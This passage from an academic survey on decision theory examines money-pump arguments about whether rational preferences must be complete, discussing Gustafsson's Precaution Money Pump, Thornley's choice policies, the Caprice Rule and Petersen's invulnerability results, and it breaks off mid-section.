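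This result affects the small-improvement argument for allowing gaps. Raleigh, in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, illustrates the argument with Chang's example of someone choosing between a career in law (L) and one in philosophy (P). She prefers neither career to the other. She prefers the legal career with an extra $1,000 (L⁺) to L, but doesn't prefer L⁺ to P. If she were indifferent between L and P, transitivity would require her to prefer L⁺ to P. She is therefore not indifferent, so she must have a gap.

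Raleigh points out that one can reverse the argument by assuming that the agent's preferences are complete. She prefers neither L nor P, so she is indifferent between them. But she prefers L⁺ to L and doesn't prefer L⁺ to P, so her preferences are not transitive. The example shows that she can't have these preferences and satisfy both principles, but it doesn't show which principle to give up. To decide that, Raleigh says, we need some independent reason to favour transitivity or completeness. Donald Regan would reject the example, because he thinks that a fully rational person would only be unsure how the careers compare.

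A defender of preferential gaps can't use Gustafsson's money pump to argue for transitivity, because it assumes completeness, which she wants to deny.

A weaker condition than transitivity gets her most of the way. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2024), in *Small amendment arguments*, extend the small-improvement argument to any small change in one of the options. The change may be an improvement, or it may be a slight worsening: a person who doesn't prefer the clarinet even to a slightly less successful legal career. Or it may make no difference on its own. Their example is a music lover who prefers neither of two performances, a Bob Dylan concert in Amsterdam and a 1966 *Tristan und Isolde*. She is indifferent between that concert and Dylan's second one there, yet she prefers the second concert to the opera. Each version needs its own part of transitivity to show that the original two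 options are the ones with a gap between them:

| Change to the option | What the argument must assume |
|---|---|
| Improvement | If X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Worsening | If X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| No difference | If X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ∼ Z |

(Here ∼ stands for indifference.)

Van Hees and colleagues prove that a single condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap *somewhere* among the three options. An agent meets this condition if, whenever a chain of "at least as preferred" leads from X to Y, she doesn't strictly prefer Y to X. If the person choosing a career had complete preferences, such a chain would lead from L through P to L⁺, yet she strictly prefers L⁺ to L. So if she is Suzumura consistent, she has a gap either between L and P or between P and L⁺.

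Gustafsson has a money pump for exactly this condition, which he calls Strong Acyclicity, and it doesn't assume completeness. Suppose that she has no gap and is indifferent between P and both legal careers, and that we offer her three tickets whose payouts depend on a die roll.

| Roll | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | L⁺ | L | P |
| 3 or 4 | L | P | L⁺ |
| 5 or 6 | P | L⁺ | L |

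If we compare the tickets roll by roll, ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 on a roll of 1 or 2, because L⁺ is better than L, and she is indifferent between them on every other roll. She therefore prefers ticket 1 to ticket 2, and for the same reason she prefers ticket 2 to ticket 3 and ticket 3 to ticket 1. The three chances needn't be equal. Her preferences over the tickets are now cyclic, and the Upfront Money Pump makes her pay. If we accept the roll-by-roll method, someone who finds the careers hard to rank has a reason to prefer having a gap to being indifferent all round, and this reason assumes neither transitivity nor completeness.

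Van Hees and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. Someone in a hard case may have a ranking that is complete and free of strict cycles, in which case she has an option at least as good as each of the others. But such a ranking is not Suzumura-consistent, though an incomplete one can be, and they follow Richard Bradley in thinking this the right standard of consistency for incomplete preferences. So hard cases may be a problem for rational choice only if the person's preferences are complete.

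They also overstate what Suzumura consistency achieves. They say it entails the absence of money pumps, because it rules out any cycle with at least one strict preference. But the dean's candidate prefers A to A⁻ and has a gap between B and each of them. No chain of preferences leads from A⁻ back to A, so she is consistent in Suzumura's sense, yet she may still make both swaps and end with A⁻. The condition protects her from pumps that rely on preferences and indifference, but not from one that requires only that each trade be permissible. Gustafsson makes the same objection to an earlier paper by Bossert, Sprumont and Suzumura. He also thinks that an agent with gaps faces a pump in which she is rationally required to pay.

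## Attempts to make the loss compulsory for incomplete preferences

The two swaps in the Single-Souring Money Pump can cost the candidate $20, but her preferences don't require her to make them. Gustafsson tries to turn this possible loss into a required one. He first argues that it is irrational for her to make even the first swap, so refusing it protects her from that pump. He then describes a longer series of offers in which she has to pay if she is cautious in the same way.

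He calls the rule of caution *Minimal Unidimensional Precaution*. It covers two-step decision trees in which the agent can first take X or go on, and if she goes on, must choose between X⁻ and Y. She knows this in advance, prefers X to its souring X⁻, and doesn't prefer Y to X⁻. The rule requires her to take X at the first step.

In the dean's two swaps, X is contract A and Y is contract B. If the candidate gives up A for B, she next chooses between B and A⁻. She has a preferential gap between those two, so her preferences don't rule out A⁻. If she preferred B to A⁻, she would keep B, and the rule would not apply.

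### Why the first swap is the irrational one

Gustafsson derives the rule from four principles:

- **The Irrationality of Single Sourings.** This is Broome's claim that, in a tree of this kind, it is irrational to pass up X and then take X⁻. It leaves open which of the two choices was the mistake.
- **The Principle of Rational Decomposition.** If a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
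- **Decision-Tree Separability.** Only what the agent can still reach matters.
- **The Principle of Future-Choice Independence.** Whether a choice is rational does not depend on what the agent will in fact choose later, and the same goes for her beliefs and preferences at the time. It may depend on what she *expects* to choose later.

Suppose the candidate swaps A for B without violating any requirement of rationality. She may then keep B. If she took A⁻ instead, her beliefs and preferences up to that moment would be the same, so Future-Choice Independence implies that they would still not be irrational. The two choices together would be irrational, because she would have passed up A and then taken A⁻. Rational Decomposition implies that at least one of the two would be irrational. Decision-Tree Separability implies that the second would not be, since A is no longer available by then and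 she doesn't prefer B to A⁻. So the first would be irrational. Future-Choice Independence also implies that whether the first swap is irrational can't depend on whether she later takes A⁻. It is therefore irrational even if she keeps B, which contradicts the supposition.

The argument assumes that a different choice at the second step would not have changed her earlier beliefs and preferences. Gustafsson limits this assumption to facts that someone could in principle measure without much disturbing the thing measured, which include facts about beliefs and preferences. He adds this limit because Scott Aaronson has argued that some facts about quantum states would have been different if we had acted differently.

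Gustafsson reaches the same verdict by asking which choice the candidate would regret if she ended with A⁻. At the first step she turned down A, which she prefers to A⁻. At the second she turned down B, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻, so she would regret only the first choice. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1987 that people can avoid money pumps by never paying for something they would regret having turned down for free. Gustafsson answers that regret about the first choice gives the candidate no reason to refuse the trade at the second.

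Someone could instead argue that the second swap was the mistake by appealing to *forward induction*, choosing on the assumption that one's past choices were rational. On this view, giving up A for B was sensible only if the candidate was going to keep B, so she must now keep it. Gustafsson thinks this reasoning makes sense in games, where assuming that the other players have been rational helps a player predict what they will do next. At the second step, the candidate has nothing left to predict. Contract A is gone, and Gustafsson regards letting it influence her now as the sunk-cost fallacy.

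He also offers a more general rule, *precautionary backward induction*, with an argument he considers slightly less conclusive. Call an ending a *rationally allowed outcome* of an option if the agent can reach it by choosing that option and then making no irrational choices. The rule says that it is irrational to choose one option over another when two conditions hold:

- Some rationally allowed outcome of the first is less preferred than some rationally allowed outcome of the second.
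- No rationally allowed outcome of the second is less preferred than any rationally allowed outcome of the first.

The rule forbids swapping A for B because the swap might lead to A⁻, which is worse than keeping A, and can't lead to anything she prefers to A.

### Paying to avoid a higher fee

The dean can take advantage of a candidate who is cautious in this way. In what Gustafsson calls the *Precaution Money Pump*, she starts with contract A, and the dean asks for $20 to let her keep it and make no more offers. If she refuses, he raises the price to $40. If she refuses again, he offers to swap A for B for free. If she turns this down, he offers the same swap for $20.

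| Step | Accept, and the offers end | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ (contract A less $20) | Go on to step 2 |
| 2 | A⁻⁻ (contract A less $40) | Go on to step 3 |
| 3 | B | Go on to step 4 |
| 4 | B⁻ (contract B less $20) | Keep A |

She prefers A to A⁻, A⁻ to A⁻⁻, and B to B⁻. But every version of B in the table pays between $480 and $540 more than every version of A. These differences are well within the range where she can't decide, so she has a gap between each version of A and each version of B.

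Gustafsson reasons backwards from the last step. At step 4, the agent must choose between A and B⁻. She has a preferential gap between them, so neither choice is irrational, and she might make either.

At step 3 she can take B or go on. If she goes on, she might end up with B⁻, which is worse than B, or with A, which she doesn't prefer to B. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution covers this situation, with B as X, B⁻ as its souring and A as the alternative, so she must take B.

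At step 2 she can predict this. Paying $40 gives her A⁻⁻, and refusing leads to B. She has a gap between these as well, so she might pay or refuse.

At step 1, paying $20 gives her A⁻. If she refuses, she might end up with A⁻⁻, which is worse, or with B, which she doesn't prefer to A⁻. The rule of caution applies again, with A⁻ as X, A⁻⁻ as its souring and B as the alternative. It requires her to take A⁻, so she pays the dean $20 for the contract she started with.

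She could have kept A without paying by refusing all four offers, but caution forbids refusing at steps 1 and 3. She would have been free to refuse or accept at steps 2 and 4, but she never reaches them. She pays at step 1, where rationality requires it if the rule is correct, so this is a forcing money pump. Unlike in the two-swap scheme, the dean runs no risk, because he collects $20 at once and never has to hand over contract B.

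The agent violates the Principle of Unexploitability if she pays and the rule of caution if she refuses. By Preferential Invulnerability, preferences that force her to violate one or the other are irrational in every situation where she has them. Gustafsson concludes that rational preferences are complete.

He adds that the dean could ask for far more than $20 if her preferences didn't change with small differences in money. The dean would make these offers over many rounds, first asking for a large sum to go away and then gradually lowering the payment.

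### Trusting oneself, and the other assumptions

Unlike the Upfront Money Pump, the Precaution Money Pump isn't BI-terminating, because the candidate may go on from step 2 to step 3. Gustafsson shows that the same modest assumption is still enough, namely that the candidate is rational, and trusts herself to be rational, at steps she can reach without an irrational choice.

His proof rules out, one at a time, every way of getting past step 1. Suppose she could reach all four steps without an irrational choice. She might then take B⁻ at step 4, so caution would require her to take B at step 3. Reaching step 4 would therefore require an irrational choice, which contradicts the supposition.

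Suppose next that she could reach step 3, but not step 4, without an irrational choice. She would take B at step 3, and at step 2 she might either pay $40 or refuse. Caution would then require her to pay $20 at step 1, so she could not reach step 2 without an irrational choice.

Finally, suppose she could rationally reach step 2 but not step 3. Going on from step 2 would be irrational, so she would pay the $40. But she prefers paying $20 to paying $40, so refusing at step 1 would have been irrational, which contradicts the supposition. The only possibility left is that refusing the first offer is irrational.

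This argument requires more assumptions than the argument against cyclic preferences. It keeps five of that argument's six assumptions and drops only the premise that anyone with a strict preference would pay something for it. It adds the three principles that, together with Decision-Tree Separability, support the rule of caution, as well as the stipulation that gaps survive some small loss and the assumption that they do so on both sides. Gustafsson points out that a reader who already accepts the rule of caution, or precautionary backward induction, does not need the three principles.

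If the argument succeeds, a rational candidate has to settle how much the higher rank is worth to her and how she ranks every other pair of options. Paul Anand objected in 1987 that nobody can form an opinion about every possible pair. Gustafsson answers that a calculator can add any two numbers without storing every sum. He takes preferences to be dispositions, so the candidate needs only a method that would let her rank any two options if she compared them.

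### A candidate who knows what she will do

Suppose that whenever the candidate has a preferential gap between an option with a fee and one without, she takes the one without, and she is certain that this habit won't change. She would therefore refuse to pay $40 at step 2 and would keep A at step 4. It is hard to see why she should pay $20 at step 1 to guard against a choice she is certain she won't make.

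Gustafsson discusses this objection, citing Seidenfeld and Rabinowicz for the idea of a tie-breaking rule. He replies that the derivation of the rule of caution makes no assumption about what the agent expects to do, so its premises should be just as plausible when she is certain of what she will do. He suspects that people have a different objection in mind, that an agent who is certain that she will follow a tie-breaking rule would be irrational to break it. This would block the derivation, because the second choice could then be the irrational one. But it conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability, and he discusses it separately as part of what he calls the Conservative Approach to plans.

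This answer doesn't settle the matter, because an objector can agree that the premises ignore the agent's expectations and doubt one of them for that reason. The most doubtful is the Irrationality of Single Sourings, which requires the agent to know what the offers are but doesn't require her to know how she will respond to them. Suppose that, in the two-swap case, the candidate gave up A with excellent evidence that she would keep B, and then, to her surprise, took A⁻. She made a false prediction, but it isn't obvious that she did anything irrational.

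Gustafsson accepts that what is rational now can depend on what the agent believes she will choose later. If the candidate is certain that she will keep B, ordinary backward induction treats the first swap as a choice between A and B, and neither option is irrational. So the rule of caution forbids a choice that would be permissible given her prediction. If predictions are relevant in the Upfront Money Pump, it is reasonable to ask why they are not relevant here.

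### Making the harmless choice later

A candidate without any fixed habit can also object. She can refuse all four offers and keep A, or refuse two and take B. Neither course costs her anything or goes against her preferences. The only danger in refusing is that she might pay later, which is up to her. It would be strange to pay $20 at step 1 to avoid the danger of paying $40 a moment later for the same thing.

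Gustafsson's principles do provide a reply. Once she has refused the first offer, she can no longer get A for $20, and she doesn't prefer keeping B to getting A for $40. By the standards that apply at step 2, then, paying the $40 would not be a mistake. So she can't assume that she won't pay it because she is rational, and if she expects to choose well, it must be for some other reason.

But the rule applies however unlikely the bad choice is. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a million that she would take B⁻ at step 4, and that otherwise she would keep A. Going on at step 3 is then almost the same as keeping A, with an average loss of two thousandths of a cent. The rule still makes it irrational to go on instead of taking B. This would make sense if she were indifferent between A and B, because any risk of loss would break the tie. But she has a gap between A and B that remains even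 when either one is made $20 worse for certain, so there is little reason to expect a tiny risk of losing $20 to make her choice irrational.

In his argument for transitivity, Gustafsson uses a weaker rule, *dominance backward induction*. Under this rule, a possible loss makes going on irrational only if every outcome the safe option might rationally lead to is also at least as preferred as every outcome going on might rationally lead to. The candidate may refuse B at step 3, because B is not at least as preferred as A. She may also refuse to pay at step 1, because A⁻ is not at least as preferred as B, so the Precaution Money Pump is no longer forcing.

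Gustafsson notes that the two rules are equivalent for agents with complete preferences. They can therefore differ only for agents with gaps in their preferences, and the argument is meant to test whether those agents are rational. Someone who thinks such gaps can be rational can accept the weaker rule, which covers every case in which caution seems obviously right, and reject the stronger one. To rule this out, Gustafsson has to rely on his derivation from the four principles, including the one about single sourings.

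The demand to pay looks odder still if we treat the gap, as Rabinowicz did, as indecision between several complete rankings. Suppose the candidate settles on one value for the higher rank before the first offer and sticks to it:

| Value she puts on the higher rank | What she does | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | Refuses twice and takes B | None |
| $500 | Refuses twice, then takes B or goes on and keeps A | None |
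| $800 | Refuses all four offers and keeps A | None |

The same holds for every other value. If she ranks one of A and B higher, she ends with that one, and if she ranks them equally, she ranks both above A⁻. No ranking she is considering supports paying the $20. A defender of completeness can reply that this is the problem with having a gap, since it leaves her required to do what no settled view would recommend. But the gap produces that requirement only in combination with the rule of caution. If paying is foolish by every ranking she takes seriously, that is at least as good a reason to give up the rule as to give up the gap.

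### Gaps that survive a loss on only one side

The dean needs to be able to attach a fee to either contract without closing the candidate's gap. The definition of a gap guarantees this for only one of the contracts. For the other, Gustafsson assumes that if the gap survives a fee on one contract, it also survives a fee on the other. He calls this assumption *Symmetry of Souring Sensitivity*.

This can fail at the edge of a gap. Suppose a candidate prefers contract A if contract B pays less than $300 more, and can't decide if B pays $300 to $900 more. In the dean's contracts, B pays exactly $300 more. If he charges a small fee for A, the difference grows and she still can't decide. But if he cuts B's pay by even one cent, she prefers A.

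The pump doesn't work on her with these two contracts. At step 4 she would keep A, because she prefers it to B⁻, so she can safely refuse B at step 3, and she might. If she refuses to pay at step 1 or step 2, she therefore ends up with A or B without a fee. She prefers A to any version of A with a fee, and she doesn't prefer any such version to B. Precautionary backward induction now forbids her to pay.

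However, this defence works only if symmetry fails for every gap the candidate has, and it is difficult to think of anyone for whom that is true. This candidate has an ordinary gap when B pays $500 more, and for Gustafsson one possible pair of contracts is enough to show that her preferences are irrational. Someone who wants to defend incomplete preferences would do much better to challenge the rule of caution.

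### Later work on both sides

Gustafsson has continued to argue for completeness. RePEc, an index of economics research, lists his *A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness* in the October 2026 issue of *Theory and Decision*, a special issue on dynamic decision theory. The issue also includes Sami Petersen's *Dynamic choice without the completeness axiom*.

Petersen's abstract on PhilPeople begins with Robert Aumann's claim that completeness is neither an accurate description of people nor a compelling norm. Petersen notes that many people also think rationality demands consistent choices over time, and that the two views may conflict even in everyday decisions where preferences don't change. In response, he looks for the most permissive choice rule, based on preferences alone, that suits agents whose preferences are transitive but incomplete.

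The online post *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* takes a similar approach. It calls an agent "unexploitable" if no forcing money pump works on it, and "opportunistic" if no non-forcing one does. It then proposes a choice rule under which agents with incomplete preferences are both. Such an agent would avoid the dean's two optional swaps and the $20 payment that Gustafsson thinks it must make.

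## Policies for declining: plans, memory and keeping the status quo

The candidate could follow a general policy for when to refuse offers, instead of judging each one as it comes. She might stick to a plan, refuse anything worse than what she has already given up, or keep what she holds unless she prefers what is on offer. Plans and past offers concern parts of the decision tree that she can no longer reach, and according to Decision-Tree Separability, those parts are irrelevant to what is rational now. Much of the dispute about such policies is therefore about whether an agent may take the past into account.

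### Sticking to a plan

Resolute choice means sticking to a plan even where one would choose otherwise without it. Edward McClennen defended it in his 1990 book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*. In the Upfront Money Pump, the dean asks for $20 to stop making offers, then offers B, then C. A resolute candidate with cyclic preferences could plan to refuse everything and keep A, or plan to end with B or C. She pays no fee under any of these plans, but under each she acts against a preference once.

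| Plan | She ends with | Where she acts against a preference |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse all three offers | A | At step 3 she refuses C, which she prefers to A |
| Refuse two offers and take C | C | At step 2 she refuses B, which she prefers to C |
| Refuse to pay and take B | B | At step 1 she refuses A⁻, which she prefers to B |

Gustafsson calls this the Counter-Preferential Approach and objects that it is irrational to choose against one's preference at the moment of choice. The descriptions of the outcomes are supposed to include everything the candidate cares about, so if she cared about keeping to her plan, that would already have affected her preference between A and C. If she still prefers C at step 3, she prefers it with everything she cares about taken into account.

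A defender can reply that the plan serves her ends, because without it she would have paid and ended up with A⁻. Gustafsson grants that this may be a good reason to adopt the plan. But at step 3 she can no longer end up with A⁻. The alternative to keeping A is C, which she prefers to A, so the plan no longer serves her ends.

The defender compares whole plans, while Gustafsson compares the options at one moment. By the defender's standard, the resolute candidate does better, since she keeps A for free and the others pay. But that standard gives her no best plan to stick to, because her preferences among the endings of the plans in the table form a cycle. She prefers the second plan's ending to the first's, the third's to the second's, and the first's to the third's.

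Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of resolute choice. In two of them, adopting a plan changes the agent's preferences or makes her unable to deviate from it. He replies that adopting such a plan would be an extra option at the first step, which the original decision problem doesn't contain. He adds that one could include this option at a price too high for her to want it. In two others, she cares about keeping to her plans. He thinks this is irrational, because having adopted a plan doesn't by itself give her a reason to follow it.

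The mildest version is the Conservative Approach, in which the agent follows her plan as long as she doesn't prefer to deviate. It can't help the candidate with cyclic preferences keep A, because she prefers to deviate at step 3. But it can help a candidate with a preferential gap. Suppose she accepts the first of the dean's two swaps, trading A for B, and plans to keep B. When he then offers A⁻, she doesn't prefer it to B, so she keeps B and pays nothing.

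Gustafsson finds it hard to see what would be irrational about deviating from such a plan. When the agent made the plan, she didn't prefer ending with B to ending with A⁻. She presumably excluded A⁻ because she could have A for free. That reason lapsed when she gave up A, so only her earlier decision now counts against A⁻.

If this is right, she isn't required to keep B, but a habit of keeping B protects her money just as well as a requirement would. Gustafsson himself says that the Conservative Approach conflicts with Decision-Tree Separability only as a requirement of rationality. As a habit, it just settles which of two permissible things she does. But having the habit doesn't rebut his argument that the first swap was irrational, since that argument applies whatever she chooses next.

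### Refusing anything worse than what one has turned down

In 2023, the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a policy that doesn't require a plan: never choose an option if you have already turned down something you strictly prefer to it. If the candidate gives up A for B, she has turned down A. She prefers A to A⁻, so the policy rules out A⁻ and she keeps B. If she refuses the first swap, she keeps A. Either way she pays nothing, and since she has a gap between B and A⁻, keeping B doesn't go against any preference. The policy also keeps her from paying in the Precaution Money Pump, because each higher fee is worse than something she has already refused.

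Thornley argues that the policy never makes an agent act against a strict preference. He assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows in advance what she will be offered, and that she can use backward induction. Suppose she can take X now or go on, and that going on leads to a choice between Y and Z. The proof is by contradiction:

- If she goes on, she doesn't prefer X to both Y and Z. Otherwise she would have foreseen that going on could only lead to something worse than X, and she would have taken X.
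- Suppose the policy then makes her act against a preference. It must rule out one option, say Y, because she prefers X to Y, and so make her take Z although she prefers Y to Z.
- If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, transitivity implies that she prefers X to Z.
- She therefore prefers X to both Y and Z, which contradicts the first step.

Longer series work the same way. When the policy rules out an option, by transitivity it also rules out everything the agent likes less. She therefore never prefers an excluded option to one that remains, and because she looks ahead, she stays on a route where at least one option remains.

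The proof fails for cyclic preferences. Suppose the candidate prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and can take A or go on to a choice between B and C. She may reasonably go on, since she prefers C to A. But she has then turned down A, so the policy rules out B and she must take C, although she prefers B to C. The proof uses transitivity to infer that she prefers A to C, but here she prefers C to A.

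In the Upfront Money Pump, the policy saves her the $20 if she refuses to pay. It then rules out B, which is worse than the A⁻ she refused, and C, which is worse than B. She is left with A, but at the last step she has to refuse C even though she prefers it to A, as in the first of the three plans above. In the standard three-step pump, the policy can fail altogether, because if she reached the third trade, she would have to choose between A⁻ and B, both of which are worse than the contract A she gave up at the start.

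So an agent with gaps in her preferences can follow the policy without overriding any preference, as long as her strict preferences are transitive, but an agent with cyclic preferences can avoid paying only by overriding one.

### Whether a lost option still matters

In an online reply to Thornley, Gustafsson classed the policy as a form of the Conservative Approach and said that it gives up Decision-Tree Separability. He objects that even if the candidate remembers contract A, it should not concern her at the second swap that she could have chosen A earlier. At that point, A⁻ is no worse than anything she can still get.

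Gustafsson added that the wish to avoid these pumps can't by itself support the policy, because one can also avoid them by having complete preferences. That is true, but if the policy also keeps the candidate from paying, the danger of paying is no argument for complete preferences either. He has to rely on his separate defence of Decision-Tree Separability to favour one remedy over the other.

Thornley and Gustafsson also ask somewhat different questions. Thornley asks whether the threat of losses would push an agent to fill its gaps. To answer that, it is enough that the policy prevents the losses and never requires the agent to choose against a strict preference. Gustafsson asks whether having gaps is rational at all, and an agent can avoid every loss and still choose irrationally along the way.

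### Keeping what one has unless something is better

A simpler rule, familiar in economics, depends only on what the agent holds now. In *Knightian Decision Theory* (1986), Bewley dropped completeness from a standard theory of choice under uncertainty and added an *inertia assumption*. Under this assumption, there is a status quo, which the agent gives up only for an alternative she prefers.

A candidate who follows this rule refuses to swap A for B because she doesn't prefer B, so the dean can't make his second offer. She doesn't need foresight or a record of past offers. If her strict preferences are transitive, no series of trades can leave her worse off, since every trade she accepts takes her to something she prefers to everything she held before. If her preferences are cyclic, the rule has her accept each trade around the cycle, paying the dean's fees as she goes.

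Under this rule, the candidate keeps A if she starts with A and B if she starts with B, as though owning a contract made her like it more. Economists call this *status quo maintenance*. Mandler (2004), in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered*, notes that behavioural economists usually explain it by letting preferences change with what people own, which amounts to treating one person with different possessions as several agents. He objects that this makes it impossible to judge whether a decision leaves the person better or worse off. He proposes instead that the preferences are incomplete and never change. On that account, the candidate's preferences don't rank A against B whichever she holds, and possession only determines which one she keeps.

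The rule can make the candidate miss a sure benefit. Let A⁺ be contract A with an extra $20. The dean offers her B for A and then, only if she accepts, A⁺ for B. The candidate who keeps the status quo refuses B and stays with A, although two swaps would have brought her A⁺, the better contract. Nobody has exploited her, and Gustafsson doesn't count missing a sure benefit as a sign of irrationality.

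In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) argue that losses of this kind give an agent a reason to get rid of the gaps in its preferences. In their example, John and David share a pizza and may be offered one with a different topping in exchange. They swap only if both prefer the new topping, so each has a veto.

| Utility | Topping for David | Topping for John |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Sausage | Sausage |
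| 3 | Anchovy | Pepperoni |
| 2 | Pepperoni | Mushroom |
| 1 | Mushroom | Anchovy |
| 0 | Cheese | Cheese |

As a pair, John and David prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either one. John vetoes trading mushroom for anchovy, and David vetoes trading anchovy for pepperoni. Before they receive any offers, they could sign a contract in which each gives up that veto.

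Suppose they start with cheese and will get two offers, each equally likely to be mushroom, pepperoni or anchovy. The contract changes the result in two of the nine possible series of offers. They now end with anchovy if mushroom is offered first and anchovy second, and with pepperoni if anchovy is offered first and pepperoni second.

| Final topping | Chance with both vetoes | Chance with the contract |
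|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2/9 | 1/9 |
| Pepperoni | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| Anchovy | 3/9 | 3/9 |

The contract turns some of the chance of mushroom into a chance of pepperoni and leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged. Each man's average utility rises by one ninth. With other offers, the two concessions might not balance. If pepperoni were much more common than mushroom, for example, David would lose more anchovy pizzas than he gained. Wentworth and Lorell therefore let a random draw decide which vetoes the two men give up, with probabilities that keep the chance of anchovy the same.

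Their general claim covers a system with finitely many options that accepts a trade if and only if it prefers the new option. They call its preferences *strongly incomplete* if it prefers some option Y to another option X but has no preference between either of them and a third option Z. They argue that such a system can fill gaps in its preferences at random so that some probability moves from a less preferred option to a more preferred one, with no change for the worse. If the preferences are not strongly incomplete, a utility function can represent them. They conclude that a system with strongly incomplete preferences has an incentive to commit itself to more complete ones.

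The dean's candidate has strongly incomplete preferences, because she prefers A to A⁻ and has a preferential gap between B and each of them. So does anyone with a preferential gap, given Gustafsson's assumption that every gap remains after some souring of at least one of the two options.

Wentworth and Lorell call their argument intuitive rather than rigorous and list several weaknesses. John and David ignore future offers when they trade but consider them when they sign the contract. The argument also assumes that the two men agree about which offers are likely. If an offer has no chance of arriving, a concession about it changes nothing, so the required balance may be impossible to achieve.

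Thornley replied that the result depends on the veto rule. In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, he proposed the Caprice Rule for agents whose gaps come from having several rankings. Such an agent should not make a series of trades if another available series leads to something at least as good on every ranking and better on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the remaining series. Under this rule, the candidate never ends with A⁻ when she could have had A, and never stays with A when she knows that two swaps would get her A⁺.

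If she doesn't know that A⁺ is coming, she may miss it. Thornley points out that she then has no motive to change her preferences, because she doesn't know she has missed anything. The argument then supports only the conclusion that someone with more foresight than the agent, such as her designer, may be able to improve her results by completing her preferences beforehand. Thornley accepts that conclusion but denies that the agent would reach it herself.

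### Offers that depend on chance

An agent that thinks ahead may not know exactly which offers will come. Wentworth raised this objection to the Caprice Rule, noting that when John and David consider trading mushroom for anchovy, they don't know whether anyone will later offer them pepperoni.

Suppose the dean offers the candidate B for A. If she accepts, he tosses a coin. On heads he offers her A⁺ for B, and on tails he makes no more offers. It might seem that she should decide in advance to swap and to take A⁺ if he offers it, because she would end up with either A⁺, which is better than A, or B, which is not worse. If an agent may meet many such offers, this reasoning would require it to settle many gaps in advance.

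Thornley answers that "not worse" is weaker than "at least as good" when there are gaps. Four tickets that pay out on a coin toss show the difference. B⁺ is contract B plus $20, and B⁻ is contract B minus $20.

| Ticket | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B |
| 2 | B⁻ | A⁺ |
| 3 | A | A |
| 4 | A⁻ | B⁺ |

Ticket 1 is better than ticket 2 on heads, and on tails the candidate has a gap between them. The same pattern holds between tickets 2 and 3, between 3 and 4, and between 4 and 1. So if she followed the standard of preferring any ticket that is sometimes better and never worse, her preferences would be cyclic, and the Upfront Money Pump would work on her. A defender of complete preferences can say that the gap causes the problem, since the standard does no harm to anyone without gaps. But someone who accepts gaps has a good reason to reject the standard. If the candidate is considering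 a value as high as $800 for the higher rank, she has a reason to refuse the swap, because on tails she would end up with B, which on that valuation is $300 worse than A.

Thornley's original policy also has a loophole when offers involve chance. Suppose the candidate swaps A for B, and the dean then offers to exchange B for a ticket that gives her A⁻ or B with equal chances. She doesn't prefer A to this ticket, because she might get B from it, so the policy lets her accept. Half the time, she will then have paid $20 for a contract she could have kept. The Caprice Rule closes the loophole if her plans may include tossing a coin at the start, because an equal chance of keeping A or swapping it for B is better than the dean's ticket on every ranking.

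Coin tosses raise a harder problem for the Caprice Rule itself. In the earlier case where the dean offers A⁺ only on heads, suppose the candidate settles every gap by tossing a coin of her own. She could instead swap A for B with probability three quarters and always take A⁺ when he offers it.

| What she does | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of A⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin at each offer | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/8 |
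| Swaps with a chance of 3/4 and always takes A⁺ | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The chance of B is the same, but a quarter of the probability has moved from A to A⁺. Whatever the higher rank is worth to her, the coordinated plan is better by $5 on average. This is Wentworth and Lorell's contract again, and it works even though the candidate thinks ahead. To get the benefit, she has to decide beforehand to take A⁺ over B.

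But the loss comes from the tosses rather than from the gap. If she picks one plan without randomising and follows it, she can't improve on it in this way. Keeping A is the best plan if the rank is worth more than $520 to her. Swapping and keeping B is best if the rank is worth less than $480, and swapping and then taking A⁺ is best if its worth is in between. Each plan is best on some valuation that she takes seriously. So an agent that may meet chance events needn't give up its gaps in advance, but it should choose a whole plan rather than toss a new coin at each choice.

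### How much protection such a policy can give

Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains proofs about one such policy, Dynamic Strong Maximality. The policy builds on a rule by Richard Bradley for single choices, under which the agent eliminates every option she likes less than another, and then any option she finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Petersen's version applies this test to the plans still available. If several pass, the agent may follow any of them that was not beaten at an earlier stage.

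Before the dean's two swaps, she may plan to end up with A or B, but not A⁻, because she prefers A to A⁻. After the first swap, she could choose either B or A⁻ if they were the only options she had ever had. But she has already ruled out A⁻, so she keeps B. She considers earlier options only to decide between options when she prefers neither, so doing this never makes her choose against a preference.

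The results require the agent's preferences to be Suzumura consistent. Petersen calls an agent "invulnerable" if it is both unexploitable and opportunistic, so that neither forcing nor non-forcing pumps work on it, and proves the following:

- If there are no chance events, Bradley's rule alone makes the agent unexploitable, even if she never looks ahead.
- If she looks ahead, follows Dynamic Strong Maximality and reconsiders her plan at each step, she can reach all the endings that were acceptable at the outset and no others. She is therefore opportunistic as well.
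- This also holds with chance events, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.
- If she uses backward induction, working through each possible later choice separately where she might go either way, Bradley's rule doesn't guarantee that she is opportunistic. Dynamic Strong Maximality does, and the condition on probabilities is then unnecessary.

This doesn't refute Gustafsson's argument for completeness, because the policy omits the rule of caution that obliges the candidate to pay. It does show that an agent can have gaps in her preferences, think ahead and choose among plans without accepting a sure loss or missing a sure gain. The guarantee applies only to the plan she follows, not to how she picks it, so the $5 loss from careless coin tosses is still possible.

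### Whether the gaps survive

Critics of Thornley's policy suspect that it protects an agent from money pumps only by filling gaps in the agent's preferences as the agent makes choices. Once the candidate has given up A for B, she will always choose B over A⁻, so an observer might say that she now prefers B to A⁻.

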